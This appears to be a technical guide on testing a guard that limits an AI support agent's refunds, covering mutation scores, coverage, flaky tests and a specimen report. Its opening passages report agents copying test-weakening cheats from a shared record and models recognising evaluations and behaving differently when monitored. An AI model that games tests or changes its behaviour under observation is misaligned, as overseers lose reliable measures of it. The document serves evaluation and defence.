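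Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

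Vaid did not study guards or mistakes that agents make in good faith. Still, the results are a reason not to count agents that share a record of their work as independent reviewers. If one agent weakens a test of the refund limit to make it pass, the others may copy the change. The same could happen among the shop's support agents. Once one has split a refund successfully and the others can read about it, their later attempts are no longer independent.

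### When the agent suspects a test

Live tests assume that the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

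An agent can suspect a test without changing what it does, but even a moderate change would distort the results. Suppose the shop's agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs. It splits a refund in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. The tests would then show a rate of

0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0136,

or about 1.4%. If the agent never suspected a test in real use, the true rate there would be 10%, about seven times higher.

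An agent's belief that it is being tested doesn't affect tests that call a coded guard directly, because the verdict depends only on the call. It does affect live tests, and it matters most for the behaviour that is hardest to script. A tester can write a stand-in for the agent that always splits refunds, but only after someone has thought of splitting them. An agent that suspects a test may never show a trick that it would use on a real customer. A guard that is itself a model could also recognise a test and judge more strictly than usual.

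Real proposals help with both problems. The shop can record the calls its agent makes in real use and replay them, in their original order, through a copy of the guard that is not connected to the payment program. It can also compare how often the agent splits refunds in tests and in real sessions. If 1% of real sessions contain a split refund, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 test sessions is

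0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

so a complete absence would show that the tests differ from real use. The agent may have recognised the tests, or the customers in them may not have asked for the kinds of refund that real customers want.

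## Setting thresholds and reporting the result

The person who uses these measurements to decide whether the refund guard may go into use probably wrote neither the guard nor its tests. That approver should ask for names and counts before percentages: each refusal the policy requires, the test that proves it fires, the lines no test runs, and an explanation for every surviving mutant. Waghmare and Sufi kept all 258 results from running their 43 tests on six versions of their program, so anyone can recount them. The approver should reject a score without its denominator, and a claim that the guard stops some share of attacks if the "attacks" came from a random generator.

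### Three ways to set the bar

A fixed target, such as a mutation score of at least 0.90, is easy to write into a contract and to check automatically. Parsai and Demeyer note that teams often move on to the next level of testing once the score exceeds such a target. But the score counts all mutants equally, so a guard with 40 mutants can reach 0.90 with four survivors, even if one of them deletes the customer check.

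A floor requires only that the score never fall. A team with weak tests can adopt one immediately. A floor can catch a programmer who adds refusals without tests, but it can miss the loss of an existing test. Suppose the tests kill 36 of 40 mutants. A programmer adds a feature with 20 mutants, all killed, and accidentally deletes the assertion about refunds to other customers, so one old mutant now survives. The score rises from 0.90 to 55 ÷ 60, or 0.92. A floor can also reject a harmless change. Removing a redundant check with ten killed mutants lowers the score from 0.90 to 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87, although the tests are as good as before. A floor works better when it applies to individual mutants, so that the tests must still kill every mutant they killed last time that still exists.

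The strictest option is to kill every mutant that makes the guard allow too much, or explain in writing why it survives. NASA's *SWE-219* treats coverage this way. Project managers must ensure 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software, and a technical authority must review any shortfall and approve the reason. For a guard, a surviving mutant is justified if it is equivalent under the policy or if another check, with its own test, enforces the same rule, but not if it is merely hard to test.

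*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) puts the time to assess and resolve one mutant at several minutes, which is manageable for a guard with ten survivors. The explanations for surviving mutants can become a formality, so someone other than the test writer should sign them.

The team can sort the mutants by running each one and the original on the same calls. A mutant that allows anything the original correctly denies belongs with the false allows, even if it also blocks too much. The best combination is probably to kill or explain all of these and apply the floor on individual mutants to the rest. No study seems to compare these rules by the false allows people later find, so this recommendation rests on reasoning.

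An average can hide large differences between set-ups, as an experiment by Waghmare and Sufi shows. In each of 60 calls, they stopped their program partway through and restarted it. Every call eventually reported success, but 25 had carried out the action twice. This happened in 20 of 30 calls when the program kept its records only in memory, and in 5 of 30 when it saved them to disk. All 5 involved suppliers that didn't recognise repeated requests. There were no duplicates in the 15 calls that combined saved records with suppliers that did recognise repeats. An approver couldn't tell which set-up is safe from the perfect success rate or the average of 25 in 60.

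### Google's mutants at code review

Google doesn't give its programmers an overall mutation score. In *State of Mutation Testing at Google*, Petrović and Ivanković (2018) explain that calculating one for two billion lines of code would take too much computation, and that they found no good way to present it so that engineers could act on it. A small guard's score takes little computation, but the problem of presenting it usefully remains.

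Google instead shows programmers individual surviving mutants when a colleague reviews their change. The system mutates only changed lines that a test executes, makes at most one mutant per line, and reports at most an average of seven per changed file. It also skips code where a test would be worthless, such as a line that sets aside room for 64 items in a list. A test could detect a change from 64 to 16, but it would also fail whenever anyone adjusted that number to tune the program. Petrovic (2021) argues that such tests make a test suite worse.

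| | 2018 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes analysed | 72,425 | 776,740 |
| Mutants generated | 1.16 million | 16.9 million |
| Mutants shown to programmers | 150,854 | 2.1 million |
| Share rated useful, at first and later | 20%, then 80% | 15%, then 89% |

In a sample of 5,000 changes, Petrović and colleagues found that ordinary mutation would produce a median of 820 mutants per change. Making only one mutant per line cut the median to 77, and skipping uninteresting code cut it further to 7. The usefulness ratings are less certain, because programmers rated only about 3% of the mutants they saw in the 2021 data.

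Programmers' responses to the mutants are better evidence. In *Please fix this mutant*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023) followed 2,806 mutants through review. Their sample deliberately included many mutants with ratings. Programmers resolved 38% of all the mutants and 60% of those that a reviewer had marked "Please fix". A programmer has to settle a "Please fix" comment before merging the change, but can do so by persuading the reviewer. Some programmers doubted that a test was worth adding or put it off to a later change. In other cases, a test elsewhere already caught the mutant.

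A team can also show its guard's mutants during code review, but it shouldn't copy Google's filters. Google's largest early gains came from not mutating logging, time limits and configuration flags. In a guard, a time limit may decide when an approval expires, a configuration flag may give the agent another tool, and a log entry may be the only record of why the guard refused. *MuRS* (Chen, Salawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns such filters from programmers' ratings, so a few careless ratings could hide a whole class of faults.

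The limit of one mutant per line is also too strict for a guard. The line `if amount > LIMIT` might get a mutant that changes `>` to `>=` or one that never refuses, but not both. And because Google mutates only lines that tests execute, a refusal that no test executes gets no mutants, and only the coverage report would show that the test is missing.

### What aviation rules ask of coverage

DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, sets coverage requirements according to how dangerous a failure would be. In version B, as Hayhurst and colleagues describe it, tests must execute every statement at levels A to C and take every decision both ways at levels A and B. Level A, for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, also requires full MC/DC. Version C, from 2011, keeps the MC/DC requirement. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE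 ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts version C as one way to show compliance with US rules.

The purpose is partly to find code that nobody asked for. Tests written from the requirements can show that the software does what it should, but they may never run code that does something extra. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to the refund guard to make debugging easier:

```python
    if customer == "debug":
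        return "allow"
```

The five repaired tests still pass because none uses the name "debug". Line coverage falls from 7 of 7 lines to 8 of 9, or 89%, and the report lists the missed line, which would pay anyone using that name.

The standard lists four possible causes of unexecuted code: a gap in the tests, a gap in the requirements, dead code, and deliberately deactivated code. Here the right response is to delete the two lines. A programmer who only wanted to reach 100% coverage could instead write a test asserting that the guard allows the refund, which would leave the fault in place.

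Missing coverage can also reveal a mistyped condition. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the requirement is that A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B in place of A. Four tests based on the requirement all pass. They would reach full MC/DC on correct code but don't on the faulty code, and an engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should find the mistake. Parsai and Demeyer point out that even full MC/DC doesn't guarantee that the code has no faults.

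### When a good score is wrong

| Problem | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails before mutation | Every mutant counts as killed | Run the tests on the unchanged guard first, and stop if any fails |
| The denominator has changed | The score moves although the tests are the same | Compare the mutants by name and the number of refusals with the last run |
| Timeouts count as kills | Kills without a failed assertion | Count timeouts separately and rerun them with a longer limit |
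| "Equivalent" is an excuse | Exclusions without a reason from the policy | Have someone else look for a call that separates the two versions, and also report the score with nothing excluded |
| Some tests are flaky | Identical runs give different scores | Repeat the unchanged run, and record whether each failing test ran the mutated line |
| Tests exist only to raise the score | New tests cite no policy rule | Check each expected verdict against the policy, then try the held-out faults |

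Hill's false perfect score came from tests that already failed. The denominator in that study, the number of refusals, later shrank when several refusals moved into one function. A denominator can also change during ordinary code review. Petrović and colleagues note that each revision of a change may produce more or fewer mutants, which can change the score by itself. Google's tests kill 87.5% of the mutants its system generates, but this is not a mutation score because the system generates only some of the possible mutants.

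A flaky test passes in some runs and fails in others on the same code. Suppose each of the four original refund tests depends on a server that fails at random in 5% of calls. A mutant that should survive then looks killed with probability

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

The expected score rises from 0.25 to about 0.39. Running the tests once on the unchanged guard would probably not reveal the problem, because all four tests pass together in 81% of runs. Fifteen runs would reveal it about 95% of the time.

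In *FlakiMe*, Cordy and Papadakis (2019) made tests fail at random 5% of the time and found that mutation scores shifted by only 2% to 4%. The effect can be larger where many mutants survive, because random failures can "kill" more of them.

Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, found a less visible form of the problem in 30 Java projects. Every test passed in all 17 runs, but for 22% of the statements, at least one test executed the statement in some runs and not in others. Mutation scores differed by four percentage points on average between runs. Shi, Bell and Marinov therefore count a kill only if the failing test executed the mutated code, and otherwise mark the result as unknown and try again. Their methods, mainly these reruns, reduced the number of unknown mutants by 79.4%. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*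 (2020), a study at Facebook, describes a simple way to record whether a test executed the mutated code, by putting a logging statement inside each mutation.

If the guard is a language model, a change to its instructions may have no effect. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) has a model rewrite an agent's instructions to introduce a fault, such as skipping authorization checks. The rewritten version counts as a mutant only if a separate probe confirms that the agent's behaviour has changed.

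### A specimen report for the refund guard

This example describes an imagined later version of the guard, which keeps a session total and rejects invalid amounts. All the figures are illustrative.

**Refund guard, version 7. One person wrote the tests; another chose the mutants and the held-out faults.**

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The policy requires five: unlisted tool, wrong or missing customer, invalid amount, session total above 100, and no record of earlier refunds. Tests prove that the first four fire. |
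| Coverage | 12 of 13 lines (92%) and 9 of 10 branches (90%). Not executed: the denial when there is no record of earlier refunds. |
| Property: no session pays more than 100 | 10,000 random sequences of up to five refunds of 0.01 to 150, with restarts. No failures, so the failure rate for such sequences is below about 0.03%. |
| Property: no refund to another customer | 10,000 random refunds of 0.01 to 100, to names that include close matches. No failures; same bound for such refunds. |
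| Property: a first refund of up to 100 goes through | 10,000 random amounts, one in ten exactly 100. No failures; same bound for such amounts. |
| Held-out faults | Caught 5 of 6 (95% interval: 36% to nearly 100%). Missed: two simultaneous refunds that each ignore the other. |
| Live agent | 200 runs of 50 scenarios. The agent proposed a forbidden refund in 90 runs, from 30 scenarios, and the guard allowed none. Upper bound: about 10% of such scenarios. |
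| False blocks | 6 of 400 permitted calls from real use (1.5%; 95% interval: 0.6% to 3.2%), all in new sessions that inherited an old total. |

| Mutants | Made | Equivalent | Killed | Survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a refusal | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Add a permission | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Loosen a check or use the wrong value | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Forget an earlier refund | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
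| Allow on error | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Block too much | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| All | 42 | 1 | 38 | 3 | 0.93 |

- **Survivors that allow too much:** both affect the denial that no test runs. No explanation.
- **Survivor that blocks too much:** it denies every second refund in a session. No test makes a second refund that the policy permits.
- **Equivalent mutant:** it ignores capital letters in names, and the shop stores all names in lower case.

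The evidence does not support these claims:

- The policy prevents every overpayment. A customer can still open a second session.
- An agent that looks for gaps will succeed as rarely as the random generator did.
- The payment program pays the same amount, in the same currency, as the guard checked.
- The tests would catch other faults of the same kinds at the same rates.

Writers can easily make the last claim by mistake when they report scores by class, as Bhardwaj recommends. Yadav warns that a result for one planted fault describes only that fault.

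The overall score of 0.93 would meet a target of 0.90, and so would the score with nothing excluded, 38 ÷ 42. The approver should still send the guard back, because two of the surviving mutants allow too much and no one has explained why they survived. One test in which the record of earlier refunds is unavailable would kill both and execute the line that the tests currently miss. A test with permitted refunds of 40 and 60 would kill the third survivor. The programmer also has to fix a fault in the guard itself, which lets new sessions inherit old totals.

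Catching the missed held-out fault requires a test that sends two refunds of 60 at the same moment and counts the payments. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes this kind of count for simultaneous attempts to use one approval. The next version also needs new held-out faults.
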